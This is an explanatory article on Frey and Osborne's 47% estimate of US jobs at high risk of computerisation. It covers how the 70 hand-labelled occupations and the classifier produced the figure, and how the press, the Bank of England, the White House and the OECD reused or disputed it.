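# The Oxford Martin 47% automation estimate: its influence on policy and public debate

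## What the 47% figure measured

The 47% figure is an estimate of the share of US employment in occupations at high risk of computerisation, meaning the automation of jobs by computer-controlled equipment. It comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), a working paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Maike Osborne, who then published as Michael Osborne. Frey worked at the Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the University of Oxford, and Osborne worked in the university's engineering department. Newspapers, central bankers, government advisers and people worried about advanced AI all cited the number, often as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. By October 2026 the paper had more than 22,500 citations on Google Scholar, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work* (2026).

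The working paper is dated 17 September 2013. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* received a version two years later and published Frey and Osborne's article (2016), also titled *The future of employment*, online on 29 September 2016. The printed volume is dated 2017, so writers who cite "Frey and Osborne 2013" and "Frey and Osborne 2017" usually mean the same estimate. The 47% figure appears in the working paper's abstract but not in the journal article's.

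Current copies of the working paper carry the name of the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment, which did not exist in 2013. The Oxford Martin School (2015) announced the programme, led by Frey and Osborne, in January 2015 as part of a partnership with the bank Citi. It grew out of the paper, which first appeared under an older programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. In the paper's acknowledgements, Frey and Osborne thank several researchers on AI risk, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

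### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Economists' standard account of computers and jobs came from David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks, the ones a programmer can write down as explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought that machine learning now let computers do non-routine tasks too, and driving was one of their main examples. In 2004 Levy and Murnane had written that turning left against oncoming traffic was too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

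Frey and Osborne argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task unless it involved one of three "engineering bottlenecks". The first was perception and manipulation, because robots were still bad at recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places. The second was creative intelligence, because software could easily produce novelty but nobody could specify what makes a new idea valuable. The third was social intelligence, because computers were poor at reading human emotion and worse at responding to it.

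To apply this to the whole economy, Frey and Osborne needed a description of every job, which they took from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's online database of occupations. For each occupation, O*NET has a free-text list of tasks and many standard ratings of the skills, knowledge and abilities the work requires. Its managers update these ratings through surveys of workers and experts. Frey and Osborne merged O*NET's entries to match the official employment statistics and dropped occupations without data. That left 702 occupations with 138.44 million workers, about 97% of US employment.

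Frey and Osborne then labelled 70 occupations, and the rest of the analysis depends on those labels. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop in Oxford's engineering department, they read the O*NET description of each occupation and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform its tasks if large amounts of relevant data were available. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, allowing for some simplification, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about.

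In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019), two economists at the University of Melbourne, criticised this step. The group had labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable, including accountants and auditors, whose O*NET description includes interpreting records in order to give advice. The Oxford paper does not explain how the researchers combined the group's opinions. Coelli and Borland also objected that the experts were told to assume the necessary data was available, when gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. These objections matter because the 70 yes-or-no judgements are the only direct evidence about automatability behind the estimate, and the rest is extrapolated from them.

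For the extrapolation Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings to stand for the bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job means working in cramped spaces and awkward positions.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

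Most of the ratings measure what level of an ability a job needs. For manual dexterity, the examples are screwing in a light bulb for a low level, quickly packing oranges into crates for a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery for a high level.

A classifier, a program that estimates labels for new cases from labelled examples, did the rest. For each occupation it combined the nine ratings into a single hidden number, $f$, which one can read as "automatability", and converted that number into a probability between 0 and 1:

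$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

An $f$ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an $f$ of 0.85 gives about 0.7, and an $f$ of 3 gives about 0.95. In ordinary logistic regression, $f$ would be a weighted sum of the ratings, so an extra point of originality would always change it by the same amount. Frey and Osborne instead used a Gaussian process, which assumes only that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of $f$. An occupation gets a high score if it resembles several of those labelled 1, and a score near 0.5 if it resembles none of the 70 labelled occupations. The effect of one rating can also depend on the level of another.

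Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and checking its output against the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. On a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the Gaussian process averaged 0.894 and logistic regression 0.827. These scores are decent evidence that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the O*NET ratings, but not that the labels are right, because the test judged the classifier only by whether it matched them.

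In the final run, Frey and Osborne treated their own labels as possibly mistaken, and the classifier's output sometimes contradicted those labels. The group had marked waiters and waitresses as not automatable, but their final score was 0.94. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) cited this as a success for the algorithm because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had since opened. One chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but it is weak evidence for a score that covers every waiter in the United States.

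If the bottlenecks protect jobs, high-risk occupations should need less of each ability. The average originality rating does fall, from 51 in low-risk occupations to 32 in high-risk ones, but the average manual dexterity rating rises from 22 to 36. Coelli and Borland found the same pattern when they compared the scores with each rating separately. It persisted in a simpler statistical model, which led them to suspect the hand labels. Whatever the cause, "safe" jobs differed from the rest mainly in their creative and social demands.

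### From the scores to 65 million workers

Frey and Osborne sorted the occupations into high, medium and low risk, with cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.3. High-risk occupations had 47% of employment, medium-risk ones 19% and low-risk ones 33%. Since the data covered 138.44 million workers, the headline figure stands for

$$0.47 \times 138.44 \text{ million} \approx 65 \text{ million workers.}$$

This is a threshold count. Every worker in an occupation above the cut-off counts in full, and every worker in an occupation below it counts as zero. Some scores from the paper's appendix show the effect:

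| Occupation | Hand label | Score | Part of the 47%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | none | 0.99 | yes |
| Cashiers | automatable | 0.97 | yes |
| Waiters and waitresses | not automatable | 0.94 | yes |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | none | 0.79 | yes |
| Carpenters | none | 0.72 | yes |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | automatable | 0.69 | no |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | not automatable | 0.69 | no |
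| Computer programmers | none | 0.48 | no |
| Surveyors | automatable | 0.38 | no |
| Lawyers | not automatable | 0.035 | no |

The 47% figure includes all carpenters but no delivery drivers, although the two occupations' automation scores differ by 0.03 and the experts had judged delivery driving fully automatable.

The total depends heavily on where the line goes. When Coelli and Borland redid the sum for employees only, a cut-off of 0.5 put 64% of workers at high risk and a cut-off of 0.9 put 31% there. Nothing in the method singles out 0.7. (The Bank of England later avoided a cut-off altogether by multiplying each occupation's employment by its score.)

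### Capability and forecast

The truck drivers' 0.79 is the estimated probability that the occupation is computerisable at all, in the sense of the labelling question, not the probability that a given driver will lose their job. Before a machine replaces a driver, an employer has to find it cheaper than the worker, regulators have to permit it, and the public has to accept it. Frey and Osborne listed these conditions in a section on limitations and said that they had left them out. They also left out job creation. In their account, technology destroys some jobs but also draws firms into productive industries, where employment then grows. They studied only the job losses, using the mix of jobs that existed in 2010.

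Frey and Osborne's method gives everyone in an occupation the same risk. Researchers who later let risk differ between workers in the same occupation produced estimates of 9% and 14%.

The 47% figure means that about 65 million Americans worked in occupations the model rated as probably automatable on technical grounds. Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They repeated the point in the conclusion, and Coelli and Borland quote the same sentence from the journal version.

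However, Frey and Osborne repeatedly attached a timescale to the 47% figure. They described those workers' occupations as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". In the introduction, they said they would argue that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". They suggested reading the probability scale as "a rough timeline", with machines replacing workers in high-scoring occupations "relatively soon". Even the section on limitations includes the phrase "the timeline of our predictions". They also opened the paper with John Maynard Keynes's prediction of widespread technological unemployment, which occurs when machines displace workers faster than new work appears.

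The rough timeline is the hardest of these remarks to defend, because the calculation includes no dates. The experts answered a question about the equipment of 2013, and a score of 0.95 means that an occupation closely resembles the ones they marked with a 1, not that it will be automated sooner than an occupation with a score of 0.75. Frey and Osborne nevertheless saw two waves of automation in the scores, separated by a "technological plateau", because so many occupations scored near 0 or 1 and so few in the middle. Coelli and Borland offer a statistical explanation that seems better. A logistic-type model that starts from a roughly even split of yes and no labels tends to push its scores towards the two ends.

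Accounts outside the paper omitted most of its caveats. On 19 September 2013 the School ran a news item headed *Half of jobs to be lost to computerisation?* (2013). The item described nearly half of US jobs as potentially "susceptible" over the next two decades, which is milder than the heading but firmer about the date than the paper's "perhaps a decade or two". Four days later Frey and Osborne published a popular article, *Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs* (2013). An editor may have chosen the title, but the article itself has none of the paper's disclaimers. In it they wrote that computers would chiefly replace people in low-paid, low-skill work in the coming decades.

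By 2018, Osborne and Frey were objecting that people had taken the estimate to imply "an employment apocalypse". They wrote that it "wasn't even a prediction" and "said nothing about the pace at which jobs will be automated away". They compared it to asking in 1900 which jobs machines could take over. More than 40% of the American workforce then worked in agriculture, compared with less than 2% now, so a figure like 47% need not be alarming.

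About half of this defence is right. The 47% was never an estimate of net job losses, and anyone who reported that Oxford researchers expected 47% unemployment had ignored a plain disclaimer. But the claim about pace is wrong. The figure itself has no timescale, but the surrounding text gives one several times, and it is one or two decades. The change in the farming comparison was much slower, taking most of a century. A journalist who wrote in 2013 that machines might take over nearly half of American jobs within twenty years was overstating the paper, mainly by dropping the conditions about cost, regulation and public acceptance, but had not made up the timescale.

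The Oxford Martin School was slow to adopt the authors' reading. In 2015, its announcement of the new programme credited them with a paper that "predicted 47 per cent of US jobs could be lost" within 20 years. The School's *Robot-proof* (June 2019) still called the estimate "a startling prediction" more than a year after the authors' denial. The School did include the correction in its November 2026 account, which says the estimate concerns technological capabilities and does not forecast how many jobs would disappear, or when.

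## The Bank of England's 15 million jobs and the press

Newspapers and magazines made the 47% figure famous well before a journal published it. In *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, listed The Washington Post, The Economist, Ars Technica and The Verge among the outlets that had cited it. The Forum was explaining the source of the widespread fear of automation, but it too wrote that the study "predicted that 47 percent of U.S. jobs could be lost".

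### From "at risk" to "will be made redundant"

In November 2014, the accountancy firm Deloitte published a UK version of the estimate, produced with Frey and Osborne, in its report *Agiletown*. It put 35% of UK jobs at high risk of automation over the next 10 to 20 years. The report was mainly about London and was fairly optimistic, as Deloitte expected new jobs in creative and technical work to outweigh the losses.

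With 30.76 million people in work, 35% came to 10.8 million jobs. Journalists reported that number correctly but moved from "could" to more certain wording. On 10 November, Bentley (2014) wrote in the London business paper City AM that a third of Britain's jobs "could be replaced", but the headline was *10.8m jobs set to be replaced by robots*. Another newspaper report, which the Oxford Martin School has on its website, begins with jobs that machines "could" take over, but three paragraphs later says that as much as 35% of jobs "will be made redundant by technical advances". The technology site The Register went furthest, giving a year in its joke headline, *33% of Blighty workers crushed by machines by 2034* (2014). That year is the far end of Deloitte's range added to 2014.

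Not every report did this. *Technology threatens third of UK jobs, study suggests*, also on the School's website, included Deloitte's finding that 40% of UK jobs were at low or no risk. It quoted a Deloitte partner who warned of "avoidable unemployment" if businesses and educators failed to prepare.

A year later Deloitte compared what it now called "hypothetical models" with the previous 15 years of British employment. It found that technology had potentially contributed to the loss of over 800,000 lower-skilled jobs and had helped create nearly 3.5 million higher-skilled ones, which paid almost £10,000 a year more on average. These figures describe the past, so they can't refute an estimate of future automation, but they do show that Deloitte never meant its 10.8 million figure as a net loss.

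### The BBC's tool

On 11 September 2015 the BBC published *Will a robot take your job?*, a web page where readers typed in a job title and got back a percentage. It had 1.3 million views on its first day and 2 million within a week, according to the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a case study for a national assessment of research. About 200,000 of the first day's views came through social media.

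*Will a robot take your job?*, by Stylianou, Nurse and colleagues at the BBC, adapted the American scores to British job classifications. Where several American occupations corresponded to one British occupation, the team took a weighted average. The adaptation assumes that people in a British job do much the same tasks as their American counterparts, which is probably fine for most jobs. The team also ranked the jobs and used further decimal places to separate those with the same percentage, which is more precision than seventy yes-or-no judgements can support.

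A worse problem was that the BBC page presented the scores as the likelihood that a job "could be automated within the next two decades", when Frey and Osborne's scores have no timescale. The BBC was giving a deadline for every occupation, whereas the newspapers had given one for the total. In 2018 Osborne and Frey defended their work by comparing themselves with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which in 1960 had correctly identified the office jobs that computers would take over but had not given a timeline, and wrote that "neither did we back in 2013". This defence is harder to accept because they had supplied the data for the BBC's tool and, according to the University of Oxford, worked with the BBC on it.

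The BBC's tool gave accountants a 95% chance of automation. That figure largely reflects the label the Oxford group had assigned to the occupation by hand. The technology site Alphr covered the tool and an episode of the BBC programme Panorama, "Could a robot do my job?", under the headline *Accountants are screwed*. Business Insider India's *This terrifying tool* (2015) introduced the tool by describing a "robotic onslaught that will annihilate our jobs", though it attributed that view to researchers, entrepreneurs and economists.

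The paper was still getting television coverage in 2019, when John Oliver featured it on HBO's *Last Week Tonight*. That July, Axios (2019) wrote that Frey and Osborne had "ignited everything from robot hysteria to outraged denunciation". In *Behind those headlines*, published that October, Coelli and Borland (2019) traced most of the previous years' headlines about massive job losses to this one study.

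The Economist published a retrospective the same year. It called Frey "an accidental doom-monger" and pointed out, correctly, that he was much more optimistic than people had made him out to be. "Accidental" is a bit generous, given that the authors wrote a popular article themselves in 2013 and helped the BBC with its tool.

### How the Bank reached 15 million

Two months after the BBC tool appeared, the Bank of England became a more authoritative source for the figure. On 12 November 2015 its chief economist, Andy Haldane, gave a speech to the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions. *Labour's share* (2015) presented the Bank's own analysis, in which staff had matched Frey and Osborne's scores to UK occupations.

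The Bank first sorted jobs into three classes. Occupations with a probability of automation above 66% had 35% of UK employment, those between 33% and 66% had 28%, and those below 33% had 37%. Haldane summarised this as roughly a third in each. (The American column beside it has two slips. Its shares add up to only 90%, apparently because someone typed 10 instead of 19 for the middle class. It also keeps the 47% from Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7, although a cut-off of 66% would bring in delivery drivers and housekeeping cleaners, who scored 0.69.)

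The 15 million came from a different sum. The Bank multiplied the number of workers in each occupation, $E_i$, by the occupation's score, $p_i$, and added up the results:

$$N = \sum_i p_i E_i$$

This is a probability-weighted count, where the 47% had been a threshold count. Three imaginary occupations of 100 workers each show how far apart the two can be:

| Score | Workers | Threshold count (above 0.66) | Weighted count |
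|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **300** | **100** | **150** |

The same is true of the British numbers. About 31.2 million people were in work, so the 35% in the high-risk class were about 10.9 million people, almost exactly Deloitte's figure. Even if each of them had a score of 1, they would add only 10.9 million to the weighted count, so at least four million of the 15 million must come from occupations that the Bank classed as medium or low risk. The real number is probably larger. For example, if the average scores in the high, medium and low classes were 0.85, 0.5 and 0.12, the total would be 15 million, with nearly six million from outside the high-risk class.

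Weighting has the advantage that the total doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the sum is the expected number of workers in automatable occupations. But a score near 0.5 can also mean that the model had almost no evidence about an occupation, and the weighted count still includes about half of that occupation's workers as at risk.

Haldane said "up to 15 million jobs could be at risk of automation". "Up to" is odd because the figure is an expected value, which is a middle estimate, not a maximum. The phrase makes sense only as a reminder that employers may never automate everything machines could do.

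The choice of method also made comparisons with the United States misleading. Both methods put Britain's exposure below that of the United States. The threshold count gave 35% in Britain and 47% in the United States. The weighted count gave 15 million British workers, or about 48%, and 80 million US workers, or about 58% of those in Frey and Osborne's data. Britain's weighted 48% looks equivalent to the US 47%, but that figure came from the threshold count. A later New Statesman article gave the Bank's figure as 35% of UK jobs, so both a third and a half have circulated as the Bank's result.

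The Bank repeated the 47% study's calculation with British employment data but used the same scores, so its figure was not an independent estimate and carried over any errors in the 70 hand labels. Gavin Kelly, who ran the Resolution Trust and had earlier directed the Resolution Foundation, a think tank on living standards, called the 47% a "killer fact" that had gained its own momentum. In *Are the robots about to take all the jobs?*, he complained that some of the most respected economic institutions had "repeated or replicated" such conclusions.

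### What Haldane argued

Haldane discussed the 15 million figure in one paragraph of a long speech, most of which was economic history. He said labour-saving machines displace workers but also make goods cheaper, which raises real incomes and creates demand for new products and for people to make them. He argued that technology had "enriched labour, not immiserated it". Since 1750, he said, British productivity had grown by about 1.1% a year and real wages by 0.9%, while the share of the population in work was much the same as in the early nineteenth century.

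Haldane added that earlier waves of technology had "hollowed out" the middle of the labour market. In US manufacturing, the share of mid-skilled workers fell from 40% to 23% between 1850 and 1910. More recently, wages had lagged behind productivity, and he calculated that the median American worker would have been 40% better off if the two had kept pace since 1970. He used the Oxford scores mainly to ask whether this hollowing-out would get worse. The Bank found that lower-paid jobs had a higher probability of automation, so technology "could act like a regressive income tax on the unskilled".

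Haldane also warned that all of these projections "may be far too pessimistic", as Ricardo's and Keynes's had been. He recommended thinking about policy "if only on insurance grounds", and discussed three long-term responses:

- **Relax:** people could work shorter weeks, as Keynes had expected. Haldane doubted that this would satisfy them, because work also gives people a sense of worth.
- **Retrain:** schools could put more effort into social skills such as negotiation and empathy, where people keep an advantage over machines.
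- **Redistribute:** income could move from owners to workers, perhaps through companies in which the workers own the robots.

These were suggestions for governments and companies. Haldane himself had a vote only on interest rates, as a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, and he ended by arguing against raising them. His argument didn't rely on the 15 million figure. He pointed out that inflation was two percentage points below target, wage growth was weakening, and the UK and world economies were slowing.

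Technology did come into it in a more general way. The committee's forecast assumed that workers' share of national income would recover. Haldane asked what would happen if it stayed flat, and found that wage growth in the third year would be about 3¼% instead of 4½%, with inflation only around 1.6% after two years. He suggested that the share might stay flat because machines had made workers easier to replace and so weakened their bargaining power, but he also gave other explanations for weak wages, such as more spare capacity than the Bank had estimated. He assumed the flat share for the scenario and did not derive it from automation scores. The committee also looks two or three years ahead, while the automation exercise covered decades. Haldane had in any case already been voting to leave rates unchanged.

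### The headlines and Paul Ormerod's reply

The Bank's press office left the 15 million figure out of its notice, *Labour's Share* (2015), which referred only to "many millions" of jobs that could be at risk over the next several decades. City AM followed the notice with *Millions of jobs at risk of automation over the coming decades*, which included Haldane's remarks on interest rates. The Independent took the figure from the speech itself and published *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England* (Chu, 2015) that evening.

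Ben Chu's article is better than its headline. He explained the multiplication behind the figure, gave the number of people in work for comparison, and reported that Haldane had called the estimate "broad brush" and possibly far too pessimistic. The headline's "Warns Bank of England" is half right, because the Bank did the calculation but the speech carried the usual notice that its views were not necessarily the Bank's.

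The press notice also distorted the speech by quoting Haldane out of context. It quoted him as saying that "if these visions were to be realised", the labour market patterns of three centuries "would shift to warp speed". In the notice, and in both newspapers' articles, the line seems to refer to the Bank's own estimate of jobs at risk. In the speech, "these visions" are much more speculative. Haldane had just been talking about artificial intelligence overtaking the human brain, and about a "peak human" after which people would be displaced as horses had been.

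The economist Paul Ormerod replied in City AM with *We've nothing to fear from job-killing automation*. He thought the speech "far more thoughtful and balanced" than the lurid points the media had seized on, though he too described the 15 million as Haldane's "prediction". He objected mainly to Haldane's worry that the economy might take a long time to absorb disruption on this scale. He argued that labour markets absorb it constantly, since companies create and destroy vast numbers of jobs every quarter and the small net change hides this churn.

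The arithmetic gives Ormerod some support. Spread over thirty years, 15 million jobs would be half a million a year, or about 1.6% of British employment. But ordinary job turnover is a weaker comparison than he suggested. When one shop closes, its cashiers can look for work at another. If machines took over cashiering altogether, cashiers would have to change occupation and probably retrain, which is the difficulty Haldane had in mind.

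### Carney repeats the figure, then drops it

The Bank's governor, Mark Carney, repeated the number a year later in *The Spectre of Monetarism*, a lecture he gave in Liverpool on 5 December 2016. He said that as many as 15 million British jobs "could be automated over time" (Carney, 2016). He credited Haldane and cited the 2015 speech in a note, but didn't mention Frey and Osborne, the weighting, or Haldane's warning about pessimism. Carney used the figure to explain why people felt anxious about trade and technology. When he turned to interest rates, he discussed the fall in sterling and the trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

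Press coverage repeated the changes made in 2014. Uttley (2016) kept Carney's verb, "automated", in the headline *Up to 15m British jobs could eventually be automated, Carney warns*, but wrote in the text that the jobs "could be lost to new technology". HuffPost UK's *Mark Carney Speech Sees Bank Of England Governor Warn* described robots replacing the workers, and opened by advising accountants, auditors and estate agents to "take note".

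Other central bankers were more sceptical. In January 2018 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the US central bank's regional banks, published *Will Robots Take Our Jobs?* for general readers. The article quoted a headline about machines replacing half of human jobs and advised readers to consider the economist David Autor's warning about journalists before growing more anxious.

In Dublin that September, Carney showed a slide headed "huge range of estimates", with figures of 50%, 30% and 9% for jobs with tasks at risk. Carney's *AI and the global economy* also included newer OECD results, which let risk differ between workers in the same occupation. He now put the likely effect at about 10% of UK jobs, or 3.2 million. His figure had fallen by nearly four-fifths in under two years, mostly because he had moved to a different kind of estimate. Haldane, however, had warned a month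 earlier that AI could disrupt the jobs market "on a much greater scale" than anything before it.

Journalists disagreed about whether the Dublin speech was good news. The trade publication Computing ran it under the headline *Impact of automation on jobs has been overstated* and gave the 10% as around 5 million jobs, though 10% of a workforce of about 32 million is about 3.2 million. The Gulf Times got the number right and reported that a fourth industrial revolution would sweep away millions of jobs.

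## How governments and international bodies used the estimate

Frey and Osborne's paper was easy to reuse because its appendix lists all 702 occupations with their scores and official US classification codes. An economist with employment or wage figures for the same occupations could combine them with the scores to produce a new estimate without consulting engineers. Frey and Osborne later wrote that they had published the data so that others could build on it.

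Many governments and international bodies used the estimate. In *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, Wolters (2020), then a doctoral student at MIT, collected results that put 59% of German jobs at high risk and around a third in Finland and Sweden, close to the Bank of England's share for Britain. Wolters noted that all these studies, like the Bank's, depend on the same 70 occupations labelled by hand. The national figures differ because countries have different mixes of jobs, and perhaps because researchers matched the job classifications differently.

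### The White House

In February 2016 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers compared the automation scores with wages in *Technology and Innovation* (2016), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President. The Council grouped occupations into three pay bands. The median score was 0.83 for occupations paying less than $20 an hour, 0.31 for those paying $20 to $40, and 0.04 for those paying more.

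The 0.83 is the score of the middle occupation in the low-paid band, not a share of jobs. The Washington Examiner (2016) reported that low-wage workers had an "83 percent chance" of robots taking over their jobs in the years ahead. The Council had encouraged that reading by describing the scores as probabilities that an occupation "will be automated into obsolescence".

In December 2016 the White House itself presented the median probability of automation as a share of jobs. In the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), officials wrote that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour "would come under pressure from automation", against 4% of those paying over $40. The title of the accompanying chart also refers to the share of jobs, but its axis is still labelled "Median Probability of Automation".

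The Council's 83% is a median score, so it doesn't give the share of low-paid jobs above Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7. Suppose five low-paid occupations of equal size score 0.2, 0.6, 0.83, 0.9 and 0.95. The median is 0.83, but only three of the five, with 60% of the jobs, are above the cut-off. The Council's figure shows only that at least half of the low-paid occupations were above it. In November 2026 the Oxford Martin School was still giving the 83% as a share of jobs. The mistake doesn't affect the broader pattern that lower-paid occupations have higher scores.

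The Council wrote that its results "demonstrate the need for a robust training and education agenda". Its examples were the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which President Obama signed in July 2014, and TechHire, a scheme launched in March 2015 to teach young people computing skills. Both predated the calculation, so the Council was using the scores to support policies the government already had. At best, the scores identify workers who may need help, and they can't show that training works.

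In the chapter, the Council was fairly calm about unemployment. It argued that if an invention made half of all jobs obsolete within a year, the economy might take decades to return to full employment, but if the same change took many decades, large-scale unemployment would be much less likely. By this reasoning, the speed of automation, which the scores don't measure, matters more than its extent.

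The December report added a timescale to the 47% estimate. It said Frey and Osborne had asked experts which occupations AI could replace over "roughly the next decade or two", but the experts had judged what the equipment available in 2013 could do. The Oxford Martin School (2016) repeated the two-decade horizon in its news item about the report. The report's treatment of the size of the effect was more careful. It gave the 47% alongside a rival estimate of 9% and noted for comparison that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6% of American jobs every three months.

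The Council's economists made their own estimate of the jobs threatened by self-driving vehicles instead of using the Oxford scores. They estimated the share of jobs at risk in each of six groups of drivers, which totaled 3.7 million jobs, taking into account the drivers' other duties. The share was 80% to 100% for heavy truck drivers and 30% to 40% for school bus drivers, who also look after children. Across all six groups, they estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs were threatened. The officials also expected automation to affect drivers sooner than housecleaners, although delivery drivers and housekeeping cleaners had the same score in the Oxford study.

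The December report called for investment in AI, better education and training, and more support for workers who lose their jobs, including stronger unemployment insurance and a new wage insurance programme. It said that most of these measures would be important with or without AI. The report's other evidence supported them better than the 47% estimate did. American workers who lose their jobs still earn at least 10% less a decade or more later. The United States spent 0.1% of GDP on helping people back into work through measures such as training and job-search assistance, while other OECD countries averaged 0.6%. The report came out a month before the end of Obama's presidency and left the policy challenge to "the next Administration and its successors".

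### The World Bank, the Taylor Review and Oxford's claims

The University of Oxford's own case study gives the fullest account of how several other bodies used the estimate. Universities write such case studies to show that their research had effects outside academia. They submit them to an assessment that helps decide their funding, so they have a reason to overstate those effects.

According to Oxford, the World Bank combined the scores with other data for its 2016 development report and found that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries were susceptible to automation. The World Bank added that low wages and slow adoption of technology would moderate the effect. A self-service checkout costs roughly the same in a poor country as in a rich one, but the cashier it replaces earns far less, so a shop there has less reason to buy it. The Oxford Martin School's 2026 account describes the jobs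 as "technically" susceptible but leaves out the low wages and slow adoption. The scores are also based on descriptions of American jobs, although a farm worker or shopkeeper in a poor country may do quite different tasks from an American in the same occupation.

The evidence of influence is weaker in Britain. Matthew Taylor's review of modern working practices, which Theresa May commissioned as prime minister, had a section on automation. According to the summary of Oxford's case study, the review used the paper's "methodology", but the detailed description says only that it cited the paper and drew on its data. The review recommended monitoring automation and preparing workers for jobs that are harder to automate. It then guided the government's Good Work Plan of 2018, but Oxford does not identify any measure in the plan that came from the estimate. On this evidence, the review cited the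 research to support general advice about skills, and the research is only indirectly linked to the plan.

Other claims in the case study vary in strength:

- **World Trade Organization:** its 2017 report used the estimate to illustrate the prospects for automation in the United States, and noted that others had repeated the exercise for Europe, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand.
- **International Monetary Fund:** in 2018 its staff combined the research with other work to build scenarios of how easily machines could replace labour.
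- **McKinsey:** Oxford says the consultancy used the research in its own work on automation. Wolters describes a largely separate method, in which McKinsey rated some 2,000 work activities on 18 capabilities and then modelled costs and adoption.

The case study also lists the Council of Economic Advisers' chapter as evidence of the research "influencing the 2014 Acts". The chapter doesn't support this, because the Council mentioned the 2014 Act as something the government had already done and did not connect its passage with Frey and Osborne. Oxford has good evidence that officials in many places read the paper and reused its numbers, but much less evidence that any of them made a different decision as a result.

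### Germany and the lower estimates

In 2015 Germany's labour ministry had Bonin and colleagues at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, examine the method and result of Frey and Osborne's study and apply it to Germany. By Oxford's account, they looked at what individual employees did, not only at their occupations, and also considered the jobs that automation might create. The minister, Andrea Nahles, cited both studies in support of further training, a central aim of her 2016 white paper *Work 4.0*. A white paper on digital work would probably have recommended training anyway.

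In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published a related study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They used a survey in which adults describe what they do at work. They measured how Frey and Osborne's scores were related to the tasks American workers reported, then used that relationship to estimate the risk for jobs in other countries. With this approach, a bookkeeper who spends much of the week advising clients can have a lower score than one who only enters figures.

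"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016) found that 9% of jobs in OECD countries were at high risk, ranging from 6% in South Korea to about 12% in Austria and Germany. The German figure is about a fifth of the 59% that other researchers had reached by giving everyone in an occupation the same score. In a 2018 OECD study, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini put 14% of jobs at high risk. They gave a further 32% a risk of between 50% and 70%, and concluded that the work in those jobs might change significantly.

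The OECD researchers argued that the numbers were lower because even high-risk occupations include many tasks that are hard to automate. Machines would take over some of a worker's tasks, and the job would change rather than disappear.

The gap between the two studies also depends on the cut-off for counting a job as at risk. The OECD's 14% and 32% add up to 46% of jobs with a risk above 0.5, whereas Frey and Osborne's 47% used a cut-off of 0.7. At 0.5, Coelli and Borland found 64% of American employees at risk on Frey and Osborne's scores. The gap is therefore 33 percentage points at 0.7 and 18 at 0.5, though the comparison is rough because one study covers the United States and the other many countries. Frey and Osborne's model put most occupations near 0 or 1, while the OECD's left many jobs in the middle, with a median of 0.48, so relatively few were above 0.7. Much of the apparent disagreement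 about how many jobs are at risk is about how close to 0 or 1 a model's estimates should be.

Osborne and Frey replied to both studies in April 2018 and were most persuasive about the 9% estimate. Arntz and her colleagues had used workers' sex, age, education and income, among other things, to predict how automatable their jobs were. Osborne and Frey wrote that, under this approach, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. Education might reflect differences in work that the survey missed, but it is hard to see why a machine's abilities would depend on the driver's sex.

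This objection also weakens a result that the White House took from the 9% study. Arntz and her colleagues estimated that 44% of American workers without a high-school diploma were in highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with a bachelor's degree. Their model used education to predict risk, which may have built in some of that gap, so the result may not independently confirm that automation threatens low-skilled workers most. The 14% study left out demographic variables, and Osborne and Frey suggested this might be why its figure was higher.

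Frey and Osborne also doubted that tasks vary enough within an occupation to explain the difference between 14% and 47%. They argued that cashiers and taxi drivers do much the same work everywhere, and that employers can simplify a job to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on the soil and weather, but nearly all of them in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor. This argument is reasonable for the long run, but reorganising work costs money and takes time, and the 47% estimate accounts for neither. Frey and Osborne asked the OECD to publish how risk was distributed within each occupation, which would have been a direct way to settle the matter.

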